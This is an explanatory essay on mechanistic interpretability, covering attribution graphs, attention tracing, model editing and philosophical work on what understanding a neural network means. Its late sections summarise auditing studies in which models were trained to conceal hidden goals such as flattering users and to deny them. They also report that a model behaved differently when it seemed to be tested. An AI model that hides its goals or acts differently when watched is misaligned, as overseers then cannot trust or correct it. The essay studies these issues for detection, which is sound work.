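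With these things fixed, the effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate. Each arrow in the graph stands for the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two features, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total before the threshold that decides whether it is active. The four-pixel network works the same way. For the image (10, 60, 30, 90), b2 is 10 because a4 contributes 60 and a2 contributes −50. The output total of −98.9 is the sum of 10 from b2, −49.5 from b3 and −59.4 from b4. The same weights would give different contributions on another image, and an attribution graph likewise describes only one prompt.

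Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To prune the graph, the researchers estimate how much each node influences the output along all possible paths, then remove the nodes with the least influence. The table shows the effect of pruning on the graph for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or whatever the pruning removed.

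| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the usual setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 55 nodes is still hard to take in, so researchers group nodes by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered there, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. Grouping by hand produces a diagram with perhaps a dozen boxes, which they regard as a hypothesis. They test it in the original model by suppressing or strengthening the features in a box and checking whether the other boxes and the output change as predicted.

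### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives an attribution graph for this prompt, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas and capital features together activate features that make "Austin" more likely.

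Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found the features for California. When they activated these on the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento".

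This is good evidence for the step through Texas, because a memorised sentence about Dallas wouldn't produce the capital of California. The researchers also chose their groups and labels before they measured the effects. But the tests are cruder than the swaps in the four-pixel network. To suppress a feature, the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which can't happen in an ordinary run. They also hold parts of the model fixed in a way that guarantees some of the predicted effects on nearby features. They rightly give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

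The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Saying that the model inferred the answer in two steps is therefore true but incomplete. Someone who thought it was complete would expect the model to have no route to "Austin" without Texas. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, found both the two-step path and the shortcuts in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, so the combination is not unique to Claude.

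Ameisen and colleagues also checked the method more broadly and found that the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. When they made the same changes in the real model and in the corrected copy, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs apparently predict a mechanism's next step better than its distant effects.

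Making a graph shorter can also make it less accurate. In the usual graph, each feature can write to many later layers, so a long chain of steps in the model may appear as a single step. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from features that each write to only one layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, as well as Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. The usual graph reduced the chain to features in the first layer and showed no mutual reinforcement. If the model does use mutual reinforcement, the shorter graph wrongly omits it.

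### What the graphs leave out

Fixing the attention patterns hides why the model draws on one token rather than another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". According to the graph, it does so because "Sally" appeared earlier. But "visiting" and "loved" also appeared earlier, and the graph doesn't show why the model didn't choose them. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" when the important computation happens in attention.

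Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap four months later. An attention head gives every earlier token a score by comparing the activations there with those at the current token. The activations are roughly a sum of features, so the score is roughly a sum over pairs of features:

score ≈ sum of (strength of feature i at the current token) × (strength of feature j at the earlier token) × (a fixed weight for the pair).

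Kamath and colleagues list the pairs that contribute most. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph, which identifies the heads worth examining.

In the "Sally" example, the important heads attended both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles. Sally counted as an aunt's name because other heads had already linked it to the word "Aunt" just before it. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from what these heads could detect at "Sally", the model predicted other typical names for aunts.

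The method also showed that a natural guess about another prompt was probably wrong. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers had expected it to recall the colour of bananas and compare that with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Some heads responded when the colour and the fruit went together, and others when they didn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The guess would have made a short and convincing explanation, and it fits both of the model's answers.

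Attention still causes problems. If 200 features are active at each of two tokens, there are 40,000 feature pairs to consider for a single head. The scores don't explain the competition between tokens either, since a head may attend to "Sally" partly because no other token scored well. Kamath and colleagues found that when a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended, the model picks the option with a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid most of how that feature became active on 1945.

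Error nodes are a general difficulty because nothing in the graph leads into them. In one example, Claude refused a deliberately misspelled request for malicious software, but almost every node on the misspelled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model may answer a question only because something has switched off its "can't answer" features. The diagrams usually leave out features that Anthropic's researchers call boring, such as those that merely indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic, even though the model needs them.

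Labels can hide as much as missing nodes do. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, so "the feature for saying 'during'" would be a convenient label for a varied collection of features. Labels for attention heads can also hide variety. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes induction heads that match words with their translations, opposites, or related family members, such as "aunt" with "uncle". The short description "continues repeated patterns" leaves out most of this.

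### About a quarter of the prompts

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and they say the success rate is difficult to quantify. The estimate also predates the work on attention by Kamath and colleagues, who present individual cases but no new success rate. The estimate is for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, and may not hold for the much more capable models of 2026.

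Unlike this figure, the 50% from the 18-layer model is the rate at which an uncorrected copy chose the same token as the original. A copy can match the original without anybody understanding how. Even for the successful quarter, the researchers say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

The estimate also doesn't mean that the other three quarters have no short explanation. In about half of the rhyming couplets they examined, for example, the researchers found that Claude activated features for the rhyming word before it started the second line. In the other half, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the researchers' substitute model may have had no feature for the planned word. A failed graph is therefore not enough to settle whether the model is too complicated to summarise, as sceptics can argue, or the researchers' tools need improving.

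### Scoring brevity and truth together

To compare a short, rough account with a long, accurate one, it helps to measure both defects in the same unit. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, take one from information theory. They imagine someone who wants to tell another person exactly what a model does. She can send an explanation followed by whatever corrections it needs, and the total cost is

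description length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections.

The first term measures complexity and the second measures unfaithfulness. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections.

The four-pixel network is small enough to test this. The table gives the length, in characters, of several accounts of the labels the network assigns to all 4.3 billion possible images. For these counts, one character can hold eight labels or one pixel, so correcting a label takes four characters, which identify the image by its pixels.

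| Account of the labels | Length | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every label | 537 million | 0 |
| "Alike if both pairs match or neither does" | About 40 | 13 million |
| The same rule with a clause for images with one gap of 1 and another of 200 or more | About 95 | 0 |
| "Alike if \|d − e\| ≤ 0.99(d + e), where d and e are the gaps" | About 60 | 0 |

The one-line rule scores badly because its list of corrections repeats the same sort of exception three million times. The formula scores best, but only for a reader who is comfortable with algebra. For other readers, the sender would have to explain the symbols, and the rule with the extra clause might be shorter. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the reader's knowledge and aims. This makes the score harder to use for settling arguments, but it seems unavoidable.

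They recommend setting a limit on the error first and then choosing the shortest explanation that stays within it, rather than simply choosing the one with the lowest total. The lowest total would suit a scientist with noisy measurements, who can't tell how much of the error comes from the theory, but with a neural network every discrepancy is known exactly. For an engineer who accepts one wrong label in 1,000, the one-line rule is good enough, but if she accepts only one in 10,000, she needs one of the longer accounts.

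Gauderis and colleagues want the description of each part to go beyond a label and be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within the limit. Otherwise "this component is a mathematical function" would be an accurate account of any component.

Their framework also makes the sceptics' argument more precise. If a model's behaviour has no description shorter than a terabyte, even a well-written paragraph about it needs nearly a terabyte of corrections. But the argument depends on what the explanation has to cover. Describing one answer, and how it would change under a few dozen interventions, takes far less information than describing everything the model can do.

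The score is less helpful with the worry about edge cases, because it is based on the number of characters, not on the consequences of an error. An exception that comes up once in a million prompts takes little space to record, even if the model gives dangerous advice in that case. Gauderis and colleagues let people choose which inputs count towards the error, so someone could give dangerous cases extra weight, but only after identifying them. The paper is theoretical and doesn't settle how long a faithful account of a large model would be.

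### Shorter accounts through better parts

The length of an account also depends on the terms it uses. Lindsey and colleagues cite separate research suggesting that language models arrange numbers in a helix and add them by trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain lookup entries, like those behind Claude's answer to 36 + 59. One rotation could replace many of these entries. Lindsey and colleagues describe the graphs as "execution traces", which show how a model adds two particular numbers but can't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Barez and colleagues describe a method called MOLT, whose basic parts are operations such as "rotate" rather than features such as "ends in 6". In clock arithmetic, MOLT can represent addition as a rotation.

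Work from 2026 suggests that even a familiar task may need more than one account. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* returns to the sentences about Mary and John and traces a separate circuit for each prompt that three language models answered correctly. No single circuit covered the task, and the circuits varied with sentence structure. They fell into a few clusters, however, so someone could perhaps describe each cluster and the sentences that belong to it. The conference version, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, emphasises that the method explains why attention heads attend where they do and that it works on the model itself. This avoids relying on a substitute that may work differently.

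In their survey, Barez and colleagues report that another recent method, which Barez helped invent, finds small, faithful circuits for individual questions in ordinary language. The parts of such circuits are usually whole attention heads and MLPs, which they concede people mostly can't understand at a glance. A circuit of twenty parts isn't a short explanation if each part takes a page to explain. They also write that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. They cite no study for those percentages, so they are best treated as a rough impression.

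A more drastic approach is to train networks that are easier to describe. Twelve of the four-pixel network's thirty-six weights are 0, which is one reason half a page of algebra was enough. Researchers can encourage similar sparsity in large networks by penalising active features, non-zero weights or attention to many tokens during training. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Draye and others in which sparser attention left fewer components between one feature and the next, which made the attribution graphs simpler. This approach would help people who are about to train a model and can accept the restriction, but it can't explain an answer from a model trained without it, because the sparse model is a different network.

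### Telling a weak tool from a model with no short account

No general procedure can find the shortest description of a thing, or prove that a given description is the shortest. So a failed search is never proof that a model's answer has no short explanation. Researchers could still make such failures much more informative than they are now.

They could start by drawing prompts at random instead of choosing promising ones, and by fixing in advance how long an explanation may be and how much error they will accept. Other people should choose the interventions that test each explanation, and should include unusual prompts, because a random sample will contain few edge cases. The success rate would then mean more than "about a quarter" does. (Whether a successful explanation also helps its readers is a separate question.)

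Repeating this with models of different sizes would test the argument about terabytes. If explaining one answer to the same accuracy takes ten times as much text in a model with ten times as many weights, Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about single answers as well as whole models. If the length hardly changes, the size of the file isn't what prevents a short, accurate explanation of a single answer.

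Researchers could test how often the tools are at fault by building networks around algorithms they know, hiding these among a lot of irrelevant machinery, and asking a second team to find them. If the second team recovered nearly all of the hidden algorithms but failed on most prompts in an ordinary model, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because an algorithm a person designed is probably easier to recognise than one a network learned.

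## Whether people who have such an account predict and correct the model better

A student could memorise the formula for the four-pixel network, |d − e| − 0.99 × (d + e), without learning that d and e are the gaps between pixels. Her account of the network would be short and true. But if someone brightened the first pixel and asked her for the new label, she could only guess, so most people would say she doesn't understand the network.

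### What understanding adds to a true account

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld thinks understanding is a kind of compression. As Queloz and Beckmann (2026) summarise his view in *Why We Care About Understanding*, a person understands something to the extent that she has a compact representation of it and a process for getting useful information out of it. The student has a compact representation but no process for getting useful information out of it.

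Queloz and Beckmann agree that understanding and compression go together but deny that they are the same. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three laws. Copying the records in shorthand would also have made them shorter, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict where Mars would be the following year. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are connected, which makes prediction possible. Compression, which they call the "shadow" of understanding, follows because nobody needs to store what they can predict.

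They also distinguish understanding from competence, which is success at a task. We usually see only a little of what a pilot or a doctor can do, mostly in routine conditions, so we look for signs of understanding when we decide whom to trust and learn from. Measuring someone's understanding of a neural network poses a similar problem, because a person who has used a chatbot daily for a year may predict its usual answers very well without any idea of how it works. A good test therefore has to include unfamiliar cases, where habit helps less.

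### How well people judge their own understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments suggesting that asking people whether they understand something, though much easier than testing them, works badly. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes their method. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

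People rated their understanding of a mechanism higher before they tried to explain it than afterwards. They overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

One possible cause is that "how does it work?" has two meanings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks this about a Bluetooth speaker and wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. People who can operate a device may mistake that ability for knowledge of its mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could easily look up, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source. A neat diagram of a language model from a well-known laboratory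 could easily make a reader feel that she understands the model, until someone asks what would happen if one of the boxes were missing.

### Tests on people

Researchers can avoid self-ratings by asking people to predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees the input, the output and the explanation, and predicts what the model will do when the input changes. The second version seems better for most purposes, because in forward simulation the explanation can give away the output. Someone who reads "the animal has slit pupils and whiskers" can predict "cat" without learning anything about the network. It also helps to have people predict before and after they see the explanations, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations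 Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does with human users and with language models.

In the experiment with wolves and huskies, far more students noticed the snow after seeing which parts of the photographs influenced the classifier. This result is encouraging, but the same students judged the classifier both times, so some might have thought of snow on a second look anyway.

Explanations can also make people too trusting. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of "Theta", an imaginary language model. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity so that they could control whether an answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether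 right or wrong. Links to sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations.

These explanations gave reasons to believe the answer was correct without describing how a model had produced it, so the experiment doesn't show that a true account of the mechanism would make people too trusting. But Pafla and colleagues cite studies in which saliency maps, which are supposed to show what the network used, persuaded people without helping them and sometimes made them rely more on wrong outputs.

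In the Theta experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. So at least some of them were reading critically, and an explanation helped when it contained a mistake they could recognise. An account of a mechanism may rarely contain such an obvious clue. For example, a reader can recognise "snow raises the score for 'wolf'" as a sign of a problem only if they know that wolves can also stand on grass.

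### Language models in place of people

Experiments on people are hard to run at scale, so researchers increasingly have language models read the explanations instead. Mayne and colleagues did this and found that a model's self-explanations improve predictions of its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to test tools that read a model's activations.

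They first had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in models' responses to real users, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min

For the inputs 10 and 2, the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, and most of those answers stated, in effect, that the names "max" and "min" set the limits. When the agent changed the names to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

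Karvonen and colleagues then gave a second AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs the agent could also use one of three tools, which described the model's activations in ordinary language, answered questions about them, or listed the active features. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool.

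The tools changed the agent's predictions, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their output usually included both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but not that one caused the other. An automatic check of the ordinary-language descriptions found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. So the agent had a list of what was active in the model and had to guess at the mechanism.

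The result is therefore evidence against these tools as sources of explanations, but not against the usefulness of a causal account. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the agent from changing anything inside the model, because the agent could otherwise have nearly run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. A language model also may not read an explanation as a person would. The subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) says that such predictors "can bypass explanations", presumably by working out the answer themselves.

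### Reading a network from its weights

The full set of a network's weights is a complete and accurate description of it. In November 2026, Ahmed tested what a language model can do with such a description in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Another group had reported that GPT-6 Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play from its weights. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 for each classifier. Claude had no calculator and couldn't run the networks.

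| Training images | Accuracy of the networks | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (vehicles and animals) | 82% | CIFAR-10, both times |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 98% | MNIST (handwritten digits), both times |
| Cats vs Dogs | 88% | Right once, wrong once |
| Fast food | 53% to 58% | CIFAR-10, all three times |
| SAT-6 (satellite photographs) | 99.6% | Animal photographs from CIFAR-10 |

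For the first four collections, Ahmed asked Claude which dataset each network had learned from, and Claude was right for three of the nine networks. For the satellite network, Ahmed asked what the images showed and what each output meant.

Claude read some of the numbers very well. It correctly worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. For CIFAR-10, it noticed that the last layer's weights divide the ten outputs into two groups, which are the vehicles and the animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs without changing anything else. Claude found the new groups but named the outputs in CIFAR-10's usual order, so it labeled the car and the truck as a deer and a horse. All nine of its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong.

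The satellite network sorts photographs into barren land, buildings, grassland, roads, trees and water. Claude was 70% confident that the photographs showed animals, and named none of the six classes correctly. It noticed that a feature for dark green made output 4 more likely, but concluded that output 4 meant "frog" when it meant "trees".

Claude apparently followed very little of the path from pixels to outputs. By its own count, which may be inaccurate, it traced 7 of the 77 channels in a layer of one network trained on cats and dogs, and used 10 to 18 of the 78 units in the last hidden layer of the satellite network. Ahmed could check some of its conclusions. From ten hidden units, Claude decided that a network looked for cats and dogs mainly at the top of the picture, where it expected "heads and ears", but across all 78 units the evidence was strongest in the second of the four rows.

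Most of these results come from a single run, and no reader could be expected to work through 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. Ahmed suggests testing the model more directly by giving it one input and asking for the exact outputs. This would show whether the model can trace the computation but, as with the four-pixel network, not whether it understands what the network does.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

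Understanding should also help people repair a model. The four-pixel network breaks its own rule when one pair of pixels differs by 1 and the other by 200 or more. Anyone who understands the formula can see that the 0.99 is slightly too small. Changing the two weights of −0.99 to −0.995 makes the rule hold for every image. In the most extreme case, with gaps of 255 and 1, the total is then 254 − 254.72, which is negative, as it should be. Raising the four weights that feed b3 and b4 from 1 to 1.005 instead would have almost the same effect. But someone who knew only that a1 and a2 hold the first comparison would not know from that where to make the repair.

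Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found something similar in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they studied 652 facts that the model knew. They located each fact with a method called Causal Tracing:

1. Run the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In this example, "Seattle" has a probability of 92%.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.1%.
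3. Run the noisy sentence again, but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers carry the fact.

They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. The edits did not work best in the layers that Causal Tracing picks out, although they should have if a fact is easiest to change where it is stored. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, because some layers are better for editing whatever the fact. Adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. In the layer that ROME normally edits, edits were slightly worse when the tracing effect was stronger.

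Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, along with several other editing methods. The tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that this happens because a model builds up information over many layers, and a change in one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal Tracing shows which layers carry the fact in an ordinary run, but someone editing the model needs to know which layer gives the most control. Tracing did help by drawing attention to the last token of the subject (the end of "Space Needle"), where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

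Later work suggests that a more detailed account of the mechanism can help people correct a model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares ways of choosing which weights to change when editing what a model knows about a group of athletes. Choosing the parts by hand, from an analysis of the mechanism, did the least damage to the model's other abilities and was the only method whose effect carried over completely to multiple-choice questions. But for a broader collection of facts, the methods differed little in their effect on general abilities. The benefit may depend on what one wants to change. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025), a small proof of concept, reports that factual recall was concentrated in particular layers but that reasoning by association was spread out.

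### A repair without an explanation

People can also correct a model without knowing why it went wrong. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that carries out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model has to choose from a list of the actions available on the page, but in 32.6% of 2,071 steps it invented an action instead. When asked to find a used Tesla, for example, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

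A probe could often detect this from the activations before the model had written anything. Given an invented action and a valid one, it would rank the invented one as more suspicious 80% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues then used a probe's weights to steer the model, pushing its activations in a chosen direction as it ran. At best, this corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, steering every step would reduce invented actions from about a third of all actions to about a tenth.

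The attempt to find the responsible parts was much less successful. Adjusting the most promising attention heads and MLPs corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions. The researchers could show that the list of available actions influenced the model's choice, but not which property of the list caused the errors. In half of the valid steps, the model could also get the right action from its own earlier steps, so there was no single place in the input to examine.

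When the researchers changed the list from computer code to numbered lines but kept the content the same, steering lost much of its effect. Nobody could have predicted this from the 85%, but an account of why steering worked might have shown that it depended on the format.

### Looking for a hidden goal

Researchers who plant a fault in a model can check whether other investigators find it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal. Teams who didn't know the goal then tried to discover it using different techniques. This is closer to real work than predicting the next output, because nobody told the teams which inputs to try. But differences in the teams' results may also reflect their members' skill and luck.

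Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version in *AuditBench*, with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

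It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58%. That tool had another model write a wide variety of opening passages for the tested model to continue, and didn't look inside the tested model. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the hidden behaviour came from documents describing it and the model had the weaker kind of training against confessing. They made almost no difference when the hidden behaviour came from examples of it.

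Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. It consulted the tools too little, couldn't tell the useful parts from the noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more capable investigator, or an experienced person, might have used the same evidence better.

### Useful tools or complete understanding

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such tests. Barez and colleagues call one side pragmatic interpretability. Its supporters, including Neel Nanda, think researchers should choose practical tasks that resemble the problems they expect with future models, and use whatever works, even if it ignores the model's internals. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it seemed to be in a safety test. Using a direction in the activations, its researchers could suppress the model's awareness of being tested and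 observe how it then behaved, without a full account of how it recognises a test.

The other side, ambitious interpretability, aims for a complete account of how a model works. Its supporters argue that partial understanding can't rule out a dangerous mechanism in the part nobody has examined. They accept that current tools fall far short. Leo Gao recommends starting with fairly loose measures of success and making them stricter as methods improve. Such measures include whether a description of a feature lets someone predict when the feature will be active, and whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour.

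The evidence so far favours the pragmatic side for immediate repairs. Steering corrected far more of the web agent's mistakes than any account of its parts did, and the best tool in AuditBench needed no access to the model's activations. But a practical test covers only the conditions researchers run it in, as the change to numbered lines showed. An account of the mechanism could be worth the effort if it predicted such failures. Supporters of the ambitious programme still have to show that their accounts do this for large models. A high faithfulness score isn't enough, because it doesn't measure whether anyone can use the account.

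### Testing true accounts against false ones

A better experiment would use networks whose mechanisms the researchers built, so that they know which accounts are true. They could divide people at random into four groups. The first would get a true account, and the second would get a false one that is equally clear and fits the same examples. The third would see only the examples, and the fourth would have the same amount of time to try out the network.

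Everyone would then predict the network's outputs on new inputs, including some where the two accounts disagree and some where the network makes mistakes. They would also try to repair a fault, and the researchers would test each repair on inputs nobody had seen. Participants could rate their own understanding before and after. The researchers should publish the inputs and scoring rules in advance. Heck (2026) recommends such preregistration in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* because it helps expose explanations that scientists wrongly think they understand.

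If people with the true account did better than people with the false one, the truth of the account would have made the difference. If both groups did equally well, and better than people who saw only examples, the accounts would have helped for some other reason, perhaps by drawing attention to the right pixels. The group that tried out the network might well do best on a small network, where a few experiments reveal a lot. People can't try every experiment on a large model, so a true account would be most valuable there if it helped them choose which to run first.

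## Whether knowing why the model answered shows why the answer is right

A dermatologist could have a short, true explanation of why a network labelled a photograph of a mole "melanoma", and could use it to predict the network's other answers, without knowing whether the patient has cancer. Why the network chose that label is a separate question from what is happening in the patient's skin, and answering one may not help answer the other.

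### One photograph of a mole

A network could be simple enough for us to see everything it does. For example, it might score the raggedness of a mole's edge and the unevenness of its colour, each from 0 to 10, and output "melanoma" if the scores add up to more than 12. It would label a mole "melanoma" if the edge scored 8 and the colour scored 6. If the edge had been smoother and scored 5, the label would have been "harmless". The rule and the scores explain the output about as well as anything could.

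Doctors know that ragged, uneven moles tend to be cancerous because pathologists have examined a great many moles under the microscope. No record of the network's computation could show this, because the network would still add 8 and 6 for this photograph and give the same label if ragged moles were harmless. If the network had instead scored a faint blue tint in the skin around the mole, we could explain its output just as clearly, but nobody would know whether the tint had anything to do with cancer.

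Even a well-established link between ragged edges and melanoma doesn't explain why a mole is cancerous. A ragged edge is a reason to believe that the mole is cancerous, but it didn't cause the cancer, any more than the flagpole's shadow made the pole 10 metres high. The cause probably involves ultraviolet light and damaged DNA, and the photograph shows neither.

### Sullivan's case that the link matters more than the black box

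The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), uses "link uncertainty" to mean a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to be about. She argues that link uncertainty, not the opacity of neural networks, is the main thing that stops scientists from using them to understand the world.

She starts with an easy-to-follow model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The coins ended up in separate blocks, which showed that neighbourhoods could become segregated even if everyone had only a mild preference about their neighbours. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. Empirical research was needed to find out whether real neighbourhoods became segregated this way, and many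 years later it gave Schelling limited support. Knowing when each coin moved, or which programming language someone used for the simulation, wouldn't have helped answer that question.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles, and its makers claim it outperforms dermatologists. Doctors already use a mole's appearance to decide whether to take a biopsy, so the network can help them explain to a patient why her mole needs one.

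Another network, Deep Patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its designers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that someone had the test does little to predict whether they will get the disease. Deep Patient seems to partly track what doctors decide to test for, and Sullivan thinks it gives less understanding of why people fall ill.

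The last network guesses from dating-site photographs whether a person is gay or straight. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight one 91% of the time, and a lesbian from a straight woman 83% of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network partly used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that it gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from. She argues that something other than opacity must explain why the three networks differ so much in what they help people understand, since all three are equally opaque.

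### Whether anyone can test the link without opening the box

Two other philosophers accept that the link matters but reject Sullivan's conclusion about opacity. Her comparison can't show that opacity is harmless, because all three networks are equally opaque. Similarly, if three plants in equally dark rooms grow differently because they get different amounts of water, that doesn't show that plants can do without light.

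They also think Schelling's model is a poor comparison. Schelling chose the rule for moving the coins and could state it in a sentence, but nobody can state the rule a trained network uses for moles. If researchers don't know which features the network uses, they don't know which link to investigate, so opacity itself keeps the link uncertain.

Sullivan's examples partly support each side. She is clearly right that a complete account of the dating-photograph network, down to the last weight, wouldn't reveal where sexual orientation comes from. But people found the flaw in the argument about hormones because they had some idea which features the network used. Deep Patient's designers, on the other hand, began to suspect a problem with diabetes from the network's mistakes, without tracing anything inside it. With the moles, what doctors know about ragged edges helps only if the network uses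 ragged edges. It might be using something else in the photographs, as the wolf classifier used snow.

Sullivan thinks saliency maps can show scientists well enough what a network relies on, which is optimistic given how often such maps mislead. In a later paper, she says that the inner details matter less than the higher-level features behind a model's decisions. She also accepts, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that scientists need more transparency and more outside evidence when a wrong conclusion could do more harm. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much detail is enough. For the mole, naming the feature and checking that the network really uses it is probably enough. After that, more detail about the network adds little, and the remaining questions are about skin.

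### Patterns that predict but that nobody can see

Naming the feature is harder if no person can see it. Suppose that in a collection of 10,000-pixel photographs, the cat pictures are on average one brightness level lighter at every pixel than the dog pictures, while individual pixels vary randomly by about 20 levels. Nobody could see the difference, and any single pixel would be of almost no use in telling the pictures apart. But over the whole picture the difference adds up to 10,000 levels, while the random variation mostly cancels out and comes to about 2,000. A program that adds up all the pixels and compares the total with the halfway point would be right more than 99% of the time. It would also be very easy to fool, because darkening every pixel of a cat picture by one level would usually change the answer to "dog".

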